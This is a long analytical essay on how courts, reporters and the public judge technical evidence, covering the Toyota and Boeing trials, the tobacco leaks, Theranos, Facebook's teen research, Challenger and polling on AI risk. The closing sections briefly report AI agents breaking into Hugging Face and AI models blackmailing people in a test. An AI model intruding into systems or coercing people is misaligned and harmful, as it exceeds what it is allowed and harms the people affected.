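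AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* explains that the defence argued Boeing's engineers had never told Forkner about the expansion of MCAS. His lawyers also argued that the chat was a complaint about the simulator, that the FAA already knew about the change, and that the omission was immaterial. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that Forkner did not testify and that the only defence witness was a Boeing pilot who spoke for about an hour.

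On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted him on all four counts after less than three days of testimony. The jurors deliberated for less than an hour according to Courthouse News, or less than two according to CBS News. Such a short deliberation suggests that they did not find the case close, but it does not show which of the defence's arguments persuaded them.

### Why the verdicts differed

| | Bookout v. Toyota | United States v. Forkner |
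|---|---|---|
| What jurors had to decide | Whether a defect in the car caused the crash | Whether Forkner knowingly took part in a fraud |
| Proof required | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Jurors who had to agree | Nine of twelve | All twelve |
| Main technical evidence | Code that jurors could not read without experts | Short messages whose context was disputed |
| Defence's explanation | Driver error | A faulty simulator |

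A juror who was 70% convinced by the evidence in each case should have voted for Bookout and voted to acquit Forkner. The verdicts could therefore have differed even if both juries understood the technical evidence equally well and found it equally strong.

The juries also had to answer different kinds of questions. Toyota could be liable without anyone at the company intending harm, and Bookout's lawyers could combine the code with skid marks and other evidence from the crash. The prosecutors in Texas had to prove what Forkner knew and intended. Experts could explain MCAS, but even a better explanation would not necessarily show what he thought he was seeing in a simulator.

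In Texas, Forkner's prosecutors relied on what his words appeared to mean and the defence supplied the technical context, so the verdict does not show that jurors ignored the technical account. The Oklahoma jury, for its part, may not have accepted every step of Barr's theory. After the settlement, the jurors discussed the trial with the judge and the plaintiffs' lawyers, and Esdale came away believing that they wanted to punish Toyota for its conduct and for a cover-up. He had an interest in that interpretation, but it fits the finding of reckless disregard.

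The verdict against Toyota does not show that a bit flipped in Bookout's car, or that software caused the other complaints. Nor does Forkner's acquittal show that the simulator was faulty, that Boeing had been open with the FAA or that MCAS was safe. Boeing had admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Forkner was not a party to that agreement, and Boeing had good reason to accept an account that blamed the deception on two pilots rather than its senior managers. The jury that acquitted him did not have to decide whether that account was true.

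## How reporters checked whistleblowers on tobacco, Theranos and Facebook

The experts who testified against Toyota could study its source code because a lawsuit gave them access. Reporters usually have to judge a whistleblower's claims much earlier, while the company still controls the best evidence. In 1994, newspapers and a professor received papers that a paralegal had copied from a tobacco company's files. In 2015, a reporter investigated the blood-testing company Theranos without examining its machines. In 2021, a Facebook employee gave the Wall Street Journal the company's research on teenagers, and the dispute was over how to interpret the numbers.

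### A box from "Mr Butts"

Merrell Williams, who had a doctorate in literature, joined a Kentucky law firm in 1988 to sort documents for Brown & Williamson, then America's third-largest cigarette maker. Cummings and Pollay write in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* that the firm wanted to identify the papers most likely to hurt the company in lawsuits. Williams, a heavy smoker, kept copies of thousands of pages. After the firm laid him off and he developed heart disease, he offered to return the copies but threatened to sue over his health unless the firm settled. The firm sued him instead, and a judge ordered him to return the papers and not discuss them.

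Copies got out anyway. A government official gave some to Philip Hilts of the New York Times, who published the first story in early May 1994. On 12 May a box of 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz (1996) recalls in *Stubbing out the truth* that the return address was "Mr Butts", a cartoon character who promotes smoking.

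In the most quoted memo, from July 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A month before the leak, the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had told Congress he believed nicotine was not addictive.

Brown & Williamson soon helped to authenticate the papers. In February 1995 its lawyers inspected Glantz's set at the university library, declared that someone had stolen them from the company and demanded their return. Glantz said this resolved any questions about authenticity, according to Weiner (1996) in *the cigarette papers*. A company would be unlikely to demand the return of papers it believed were forgeries, and nobody had asked for the food-delivery hoaxer's fake paper back. The New York Times' first story, reprinted as the Roanoke Times' *Tobacco Company Kept Studies Quiet*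 (1994), had already contained strong evidence that the papers were real. It reported that the company would not comment on the documents but had sent a letter suggesting that a law firm's former employee had stolen them.

A general claim of theft does not prove that every page is genuine, since someone could have added a forgery to the box. Glantz's team had some protection against this because it also used documents from Congress and the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco (BAT), Brown & Williamson's parent company. Brown & Williamson had itself released some documents to counter the press stories.

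Williams's motives were often attacked. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) reports that the company filed statements from former colleagues who called him dishonest and "a conniving opportunist". He had tried to make money from the papers, but this did not change what Yeaman had written in 1963.

How Williams got the papers mattered more for completeness. His job was to look for damaging material, so his copies were probably much more damaging than a random sample of the company's files. They could show that senior people had called nicotine addictive, but not how often colleagues had disagreed. In Frontline's interview *philip hilts*, Hilts says that papers from Philip Morris and American Tobacco later showed much the same research and even some similar phrases. Those papers did not come from Williams, so they are useful corroboration.

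### The suit to get the papers back

Brown & Williamson first tried to recover the documents by subpoenaing two members of Congress to bring their copies to the offices of the company's lawyers. The congressmen feared that the copies would reveal who had supplied the documents. In *Maddox v. Williams*, federal judge Greene (1994) blocked the subpoenas because the Constitution protects congressional investigations from such interference. He also warned that if the "stolen goods" argument succeeded, a company could bury evidence of a danger to the public by complaining about how the evidence got out.

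So many people wanted to see Glantz's box that he gave it to the university library. Only one person at a time could use the papers there, so the librarians decided to scan them, first for a CD-ROM and then for the web. The company sent private investigators to watch the reading room and sued the university.

These decisions by the librarians greatly strengthened the university's defence. The company was now asking a court to stop a publication in advance, which American judges rarely do, rather than just trying to recover a box from a professor's office. Its claim of stolen property was also weak because the library held only copies and nothing was missing from the company's files. On 29 June 1995 the California Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the library began posting the papers within a day.

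### Scientists review the leak

Glantz recruited specialists in nicotine addiction, law and science policy, and they wrote five papers about the documents. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) sent the papers to eight reviewers instead of the usual three, Weiner reports, and published all five on 19 July 1995.

*Nicotine and addiction* (1995), one of the five papers, traced research and comments by employees of Brown & Williamson and BAT from 1962 to 1984. A record that long is stronger evidence than a single memo, which can reflect one person's opinion or a bad day. Another paper showed that lawyers had controlled company-sponsored research and that the company had sent damaging findings to its legal department, where it could claim they were confidential legal material. A reporter could quote the memos without help, but judging whether the secret nicotine experiments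 were sound took scientific training.

Peer reviewers could check whether the papers' conclusions followed from the documents, but they could not tell which documents Williams had left behind. The title of the introductory paper, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), refers to this limit.

*AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995), an article in *The Lancet*, called the findings "hardly new" because the national press had reported most of them a year earlier. That was fair about the main findings, but Hilts had seen only about a tenth of the material Glantz received. The stronger reason for caution is that JAMA mixed science with campaigning. In the same issue, the trustees of the American Medical Association, which publishes the journal, promised to use political weapons against the tobacco industry. A sceptical reader might reasonably have wondered whether the journal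 would have accepted a paper defending the company.

The online archive let that reader check, and it is useful even for small points. Glantz wrote in 1996 that the actor Sylvester Stallone had agreed to smoke the company's cigarettes in six films for $50,000, while Weiner says it was five films for $500,000. In the letter itself, Stallone promises at least five films for $500,000.

Lawsuits later forced the industry to release far more. A 1998 settlement with Minnesota required tobacco companies to put millions of documents in public depositories, according to UCSF's *litigation documents*. Cummings and Pollay put the total at about 33 million pages, so researchers no longer had to rely on one paralegal's selection. By May 2025, UCSF's archive, which now covers several industries, held more than 24 million documents (Glantz, 2025, *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available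 here*).

### Jeffrey Wigand's interview

Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in March 1993. Like the AI employees who spoke to Axios, he offered testimony, but he gave his name, and reporters could verify that he had held a senior post. In August 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that Sandefur had refused to pursue a safer cigarette and had kept coumarin, a cancer-causing flavouring, in a pipe tobacco to protect sales.

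The producer, Lowell Bergman, wanted another month or two to look for witnesses and documents that supported Wigand, but CBS's lawyers stopped him in early November. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the lawyers feared Brown & Williamson would sue the network for persuading him to break it. Shepard (1996) notes in *Fighting Back* that a company bringing such a suit can attack how reporters got a story without having to show that the story is false.

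CBS had made itself more vulnerable by paying Wigand $12,000 as a consultant on an earlier story, promising to cover his costs if the company sued him for libel, and promising not to broadcast the interview without his approval. These promises do not show that Wigand lied, but viewers should have known about them. On 12 November CBS broadcast a programme about the tobacco papers that included an interview with Glantz but left Wigand out (Glantz (2025), in *This is not the first time a sale of CBS caused problems*).

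Other news organisations published Wigand's allegations while CBS delayed its interview. The New York Daily News published the main ones on 17 November. In January the Wall Street Journal published sworn testimony he had given in a Mississippi lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* describes that testimony as sealed. CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February 1996.

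The leaked papers helped corroborate Wigand. He said colleagues had told him that the company did no research on nicotine's effects, and the papers showed that it had. CBS also cited company documents showing coumarin in the pipe tobacco until at least 1992, according to the transcript that Senator Frank Lautenberg put in the Congressional Record (Lautenberg (1996), in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*). The papers could not confirm Wigand's private conversations with Sandefur, whose lawyers called his account of them absolutely false. A careful viewer could therefore have accepted that the company used coumarin but been less sure what Sandefur had told Wigand.

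### Testing Theranos from outside

Theranos, founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. It sold the tests in Walgreens pharmacies but let almost nobody examine its main device, the Edison.

Tyler Shultz, a Theranos employee whose grandfather sat on the board, looked at the data behind the company's syphilis test. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who investigated Theranos, gives the figures in his book *Bad Blood* (2018). Theranos had tested 247 blood samples, 66 of which were known to be positive. Its Edison devices caught 65% of the positive samples in one run and 80% in another, or about 43 and 53 of the 66. Yet the company's report gave the test's sensitivity, the share of infected samples it detects, as 95%, or about 63 of the 66, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

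Shultz's colleague Erika Cheung worked in the laboratory that tested patients' blood. Laboratories check their machines by running samples whose correct values they already know. Cheung saw the Edisons fail these checks repeatedly, and saw staff discard inconvenient readings as outliers until a check passed. Each remaining reading may have been genuine, but the result was still misleading, as it would be if someone reported only a model's best 50 runs out of 2,000.

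In March 2014 Shultz wrote to New York State's health department under a false name. He asked whether a laboratory could take official accuracy tests on ordinary commercial machines while testing patients on its own device. An official replied that this would be a form of cheating. The official could answer without seeing an Edison because Shultz had turned a technical dispute into a question about the rules. But the answer depended on Shultz describing Theranos's practice accurately. Shultz complained to Holmes, got a scathing reply from the company's president, Sunny Balwani, and resigned. Cheung left soon afterwards.

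Carreyrou got a tip in February 2015 from a pathologist who wrote a blog. He found Theranos's former laboratory director and then other former employees, including Shultz and Cheung. Four of them told him the Edison handled only a small fraction of the tests Theranos sold. One said it handled just 15 at the end of 2014, when the company offered more than 200. Shultz and Cheung were not fully independent witnesses, because they were friends who had discussed their worries at work. Emails from the time helped by showing that the employees had raised the problems before any reporter called.

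Carreyrou also found doctors in Arizona whose patients had received alarming results from Theranos. One patient went to an emergency room, where new tests came back normal. Carreyrou and one of the doctors, Adrienne Stewart, had their own blood tested by both Theranos and LabCorp, a large conventional laboratory. Theranos marked as abnormal four of Carreyrou's values that LabCorp found normal. It measured Stewart's cortisol, a hormone, at less than 1 microgram per decilitre, while LabCorp measured it at 18.8.

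When two laboratories disagree, either could be wrong. Stewart's case was clearer because a level below 1 usually means a serious illness, and she showed no sign of one. But reporters could not calculate an error rate from a few discrepancies. In July 2015 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran a better comparison by sending 60 healthy adults to Theranos and two conventional laboratories. Theranos marked results as abnormal about 1.6 times as often as the others. The researchers did not need the company's permission, because anyone in Arizona could buy its tests.

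Theranos's lawyers told the Journal that the company's methods were trade secrets and would not say which tests used the Edison, its own device. They also threatened to sue former employees. Shultz refused to sign the statements Theranos wanted from him, and his family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Even if its methods were trade secrets, Theranos could have told the Journal how many tests ran on the Edison without explaining how the device worked.

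The Journal published Carreyrou's first article in October 2015. Holmes denied its claims and pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared one of the company's tests, for a herpes virus. The clearance was good evidence about that test but very little evidence about the company's other tests.

Cheung had meanwhile written to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived in September 2015 and could demand the records that Theranos had refused to show reporters. In January 2016 the agency announced that problems at the California laboratory, mainly with a blood-clotting test, posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. Inspectors also found that the Edisons had often failed the kind of checks Cheung had described. Theranos later voided all the Edison results it had given patients in 2014 and 2015.

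### The verdict on Elizabeth Holmes

In January 2022 a California jury convicted Holmes of four counts of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so. It acquitted her of four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others concerning investors. A judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

The acquittals do not mean that the tests worked. Prosecutors had to prove that Holmes intended to cheat patients, which was harder than proving it for investors, several of whom she had dealt with personally. They also lacked a database of patients' results, because in 2018 Theranos gave them a copy that nobody could open without a missing key, and then dismantled the original system. Jurors heard from individual patients who had received wrong results, but prosecutors could not give them an overall error rate. Six months later, a separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12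 counts, including those about patients.

### One in three teenage girls

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, got in touch with Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, in late 2020. Before leaving the company in May 2021, she photographed thousands of pages of internal documents on her computer screen. The newspaper began its series on the documents that September, and Haugen revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* in October.

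On 29 September, 15 days after the Journal's article about the slides on Instagram and teenagers, Facebook published two of the slide presentations with its own comments added. This confirmed that the slides were authentic, which Facebook had not disputed. The Journal then published the presentations it had used, so readers could compare the original slides with the newspaper's and the company's interpretations.

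The most disputed slide was headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The Journal reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

Only girls who had reported a recent problem with body image answered the question about Instagram's effect. If, for example, 40% of the girls surveyed had such a problem, 32% of that group would be about 13% of all the girls surveyed. In that case, reporting the result as "Instagram harms a third of teenage girls" would overstate it by a factor of two and a half.

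NPR reported that the result came from only about 150 respondents. The answers then break down roughly as follows.

| Instagram's effect, according to the girls | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Made it worse | 32% | 48 |
| Made no difference | 46% | 69 |
| Made it better | 22% | 33 |

The 32% figure comes from 150 answers, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 25 to 40%, even if the girls were a random sample of those with the problem. The survey is also only weak evidence that Instagram made body image worse for more girls than it helped. Of the 81 girls who reported any change, 48 (59%) said it was for the worse, and a sample of that size could fairly easily give that result if the true split were even.

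Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, replied that the Journal had misread the work. She wrote that some of it involved only 40 teenagers and that none of it could show that Instagram caused the problems. She was right about causation, because teenagers cannot reliably tell what their mood would have been without Instagram. Her point about sample size was weaker, because the figure of 40 did not apply to the survey behind the disputed slide.

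Raychoudhury also stressed that on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than hurt. Those answers came from the same kind of survey question as the result on body image. Facebook could not fairly dismiss that result on the grounds that self-reports are too weak to show how Instagram affects teenagers, then use the other self-reports for reassurance.

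The slides were much stronger evidence of what Facebook's staff had told their colleagues than of Instagram's effect on teenagers. Facebook's researchers had considered the finding serious enough to put "we make" in a heading, whatever the company later wrote about causation. Outsiders could measure Instagram's effect by paying some teenagers to stop using it and comparing them with others who carried on. But only Facebook could see its records of what each teenager had viewed, or change what the app showed them.

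### How long the checks took

| Check | What it needed from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating the tobacco papers | A reaction to the leak | Before the first story appeared |
| Scientific review of the tobacco papers | Nothing | 14 months from the box to publication |
| Corroborating and broadcasting Wigand | Nothing | Almost six months, including CBS's legal delay |
| Interviews and comparison blood tests on Theranos | Nothing beyond tests on public sale | Eight months from the tip to the first article |
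| Inspecting Theranos's laboratory | Records that the law required it to show | Four months from arrival to the public warning |
| Authenticating Facebook's slides | Its decision to publish them | 15 days after the Journal's article |

Authenticating the tobacco and Facebook documents was quick because the companies' reactions only made sense if the documents were genuine. Interpreting the evidence took much longer, even for people who did not need the company's help. A newspaper with a week to decide whether to publish could still have sent a reporter to buy a Theranos test and repeat it at another laboratory, since both results would normally arrive within days.

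## The Challenger disaster and what the public takes from a demonstration

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had found 11 months earlier that the rubber seals in those joints recovered their shape slowly in the cold. The public saw the same effect two weeks after the accident, when the physicist Richard Feynman put a piece of the rubber in iced water.

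### What the engineers had measured

Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between them. At ignition, the pressure inside the booster widened the gap in each joint, and the rings had to fill it within a fraction of a second. If hot gas got past the first ring, only the second could stop it from burning through the side of the booster.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a test that Thiokol ran in early 1985. Engineers squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as a joint would open in flight. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Thiokol sent these results in August to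 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters.

The tests followed a launch in January 1985 when the O-rings were at a calculated 53°F (12°C), their coldest launch temperature so far. Gas had got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. In July a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, wrote to the company's vice-president of engineering about a later seal failure in a rocket's nozzle. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

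### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with 26°F (−3°C) forecast for the launch, Thiokol's engineers held a telephone conference with NASA. They faxed 13 charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had taken his first chart, on the general weakness of the joint, unchanged from an earlier briefing in Washington. He used his second to explain that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease, so the rings would take longer to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

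Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the 53°F launch had left much more soot, which he had seen himself. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't.

A NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour. One of them told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then approved the launch. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Lund, who had changed his mind that night, agreed: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". As in the Horizon prosecutions,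 the burden of proof fell on those who doubted the machine.

### A piece of rubber in iced water

When the Rogers Commission questioned NASA in public on 11 February, Feynman told Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, that he had taken some rubber from a seal, put it in iced water and squeezed it. When he released the pressure, the rubber did not spring back for at least a few seconds. "I believe that has some significance for our problem," he said. His whole statement in the Commission's record would take less than a minute to read aloud.

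The next witness was Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst. The New York Times had just reported on a memo he wrote in July 1985 about the O-rings. Rogers asked him repeatedly whether he was qualified to judge safety, and Cook agreed that he was not. That objection did not apply to the iced-water demonstration, because its result did not depend on anyone's qualifications.

Feynman's demonstration showed that this rubber is slow to recover at 32°F, which made the cold a plausible cause of the leak. He didn't describe testing a second piece at room temperature for comparison, and Thiokol's plate test suggests that a warm piece might have been slow too. Slow rubber did not always lead to disaster. Shuttles had survived launches at 75°F, and five of Challenger's six joints of this type held in the same cold, as Feynman later pointed out to Boisjoly.

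The demonstration also left out other reasons why seals failed. For example, NASA checked the O-rings for leaks by pumping in air, which could blow holes in the putty that protected them. As NASA raised the test pressure, the share of flights with O-ring trouble in the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 88%. The demonstration also could not show who had known about the problem or why they had launched anyway.

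Before his iced-water demonstration that morning, Feynman warned that the obvious explanation of an accident is often flawed, and asked people not to conclude that the seals were to blame. The Rogers Commission eventually blamed the seals, after finding that no other part of the shuttle had contributed.

### Whether a better chart would have stopped the launch

When managers discussed temperature that night, they compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage to the comparison.

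| Calculated O-ring temperature | Earlier flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding all four of the coldest flights among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, drew the comparison as a graph, with temperature along the bottom and a damage score up the side. In his book *Visual Explanations* he blamed the engineers for not doing the same. With the right graph, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". AskTog, a website on software design, repeats the claim as fact and adds that the seven astronauts would still be alive.

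Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph because they had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two launches, at 53 and 75°F. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at all the launches, but he never received them. Even the air temperatures might have misled people, because the air was at 64°F when the shuttle with the 53°F O-rings took off after several cold days.

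The reply also argues that Tufte measured the wrong thing. The engineers feared that gas would blow past a ring that had not sealed, but his score combined such leaks with erosion and heat damage. In the January 1985 launch, gas blackened the grease over 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of another's. The 75°F launch left only light grey soot over 30 to 40 degrees.

Boisjoly was defending his own work, but the point about missing data is convincing. A third complaint, that Tufte mixed up air and O-ring temperatures, is weaker. Tufte labelled his axis as joint temperature, and the Commission had sorted all 24 earlier flights by calculated O-ring temperature, so he could have used those figures.

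In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 of the earlier launches to fit a curve for the probability of O-ring damage at each temperature. They extended it to 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at Challenger's launch. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at that temperature at at least 13%, compared with about 2% at 60°F. A University of Waterloo statistics course uses the case to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

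The estimate for 31°F assumes the curve still holds 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. If it is about right, roughly seven out of eight launches would have survived the same cold, so even a perfect analysis could not have proved that Challenger would fail. Even at 60°F, the estimated risk was 2% per flight, and with the 24 flights a year NASA was planning, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in a year would be about 38%. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers thought no shuttle should fly until Thiokol had fixed the joint, but they had already lost that argument in August.

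A full graph would have strengthened the engineers' case. But NASA's two most senior launch officials were not on the call, and Marshall's managers never told them about it. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. That supports Tufte's view that evidence could have changed the outcome, but it puts more of the blame on the managers who did not pass the evidence on than on the engineers' charts.

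### Experiments on evidence of AI danger

There are few good experiments on how the public interprets evidence of AI danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing different kinds of evidence. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to show how they react as they listen.

In late July, Engagious played conservatives and liberals a script that relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

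The listeners who had dismissed the experts took the incident seriously. But Engagious gives no sample size, had no control group, and changed other parts of the script at the same time. It also measured whether the story persuaded people, not whether they understood what had happened.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at Harvard in March 2026, taken before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI will kill everyone. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. Respondents had chosen to attend and answered soon after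 hearing the case, and there was no comparison group, so the survey cannot show how long the change lasted or how other people would react.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) tested what 960 American participants noticed when they read scenarios in which AI systems failed. Eight experts had first checked what each scenario illustrated. Participants spotted a wide range of risks but knew less about harms that arise from how companies develop the systems. The study did not test whether a scenario changed anyone's beliefs.

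A better experiment would randomly assign people to learn about the same incident from a log, a transcript, a short film or an expert's warning. It would include a false version and measure people's understanding as well as their alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in belief from 50% to 55%, it would need about 1,560 people in each group.

### Polls before and after July 2026

Polls cannot isolate the effect of the break-in either. Americans were worried about AI before it happened. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Because the two polls asked different questions,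 comparing them does not show whether opinion changed between June and September.

Other events in those months could also have changed people's minds. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll, published in mid-September, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. That poll followed a series of warnings from people in the industry. In October, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view.

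Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, so some answered before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in and others afterwards. Thirty percent felt angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024, but nobody can tell how much of that rise came in the last week or two. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing if they had to choose between accurate and inaccurate. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

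The best baseline is probably the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel. The survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's admission, and repeated questions from a survey that spring. Asking those questions again would show how opinion had changed since the break-in, though other events would complicate the result.

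Political views matter too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The Engagious groups suggest that conservatives may respond to the Hugging Face story when they hear it. If most people never heard it, a national poll could show little effect even from very persuasive evidence.

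### Vivid demonstrations and unread reports

A demonstration can persuade people whether or not it is accurate. ABC's film of a racing Toyota used a shot from a parked car, and many people heard about the AI blackmail test without learning that the researchers had ruled out other options. Some of the August focus groups compared the Hugging Face break-in to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so they may have been reacting partly to films they remembered. At Harvard, the people who knew least changed their views most, perhaps because they had learned something new, or perhaps because they were less able to question the speakers.

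But reports that nobody reads also do harm. Thiokol's measurements were more informative than Feynman's iced-water demonstration. NASA had them five months before the launch, but the officials who could have stopped it did not know about the effect of cold on the seals. Most of the August focus groups had also never heard of the Hugging Face break-in, although both companies had disclosed it in July.

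A good demonstration can lead people to the fuller evidence if that evidence is available and the presenter does not claim too much. Feynman described what one material did at one temperature, and the Commission published the supporting measurements. Someone demonstrating a dangerous AI model could show an ordinary run beside the alarming one, say how many attempts it took to produce the alarming run, and publish all the transcripts.

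It also helps to ask whether a demonstration could have failed. Feynman's rubber might have sprung back at once, which would have counted against his idea. The rewired Toyota was going to accelerate regardless of what had caused the real accidents. The blackmail experiments put models under heavy pressure, but a model could still avoid blackmail, and some did.
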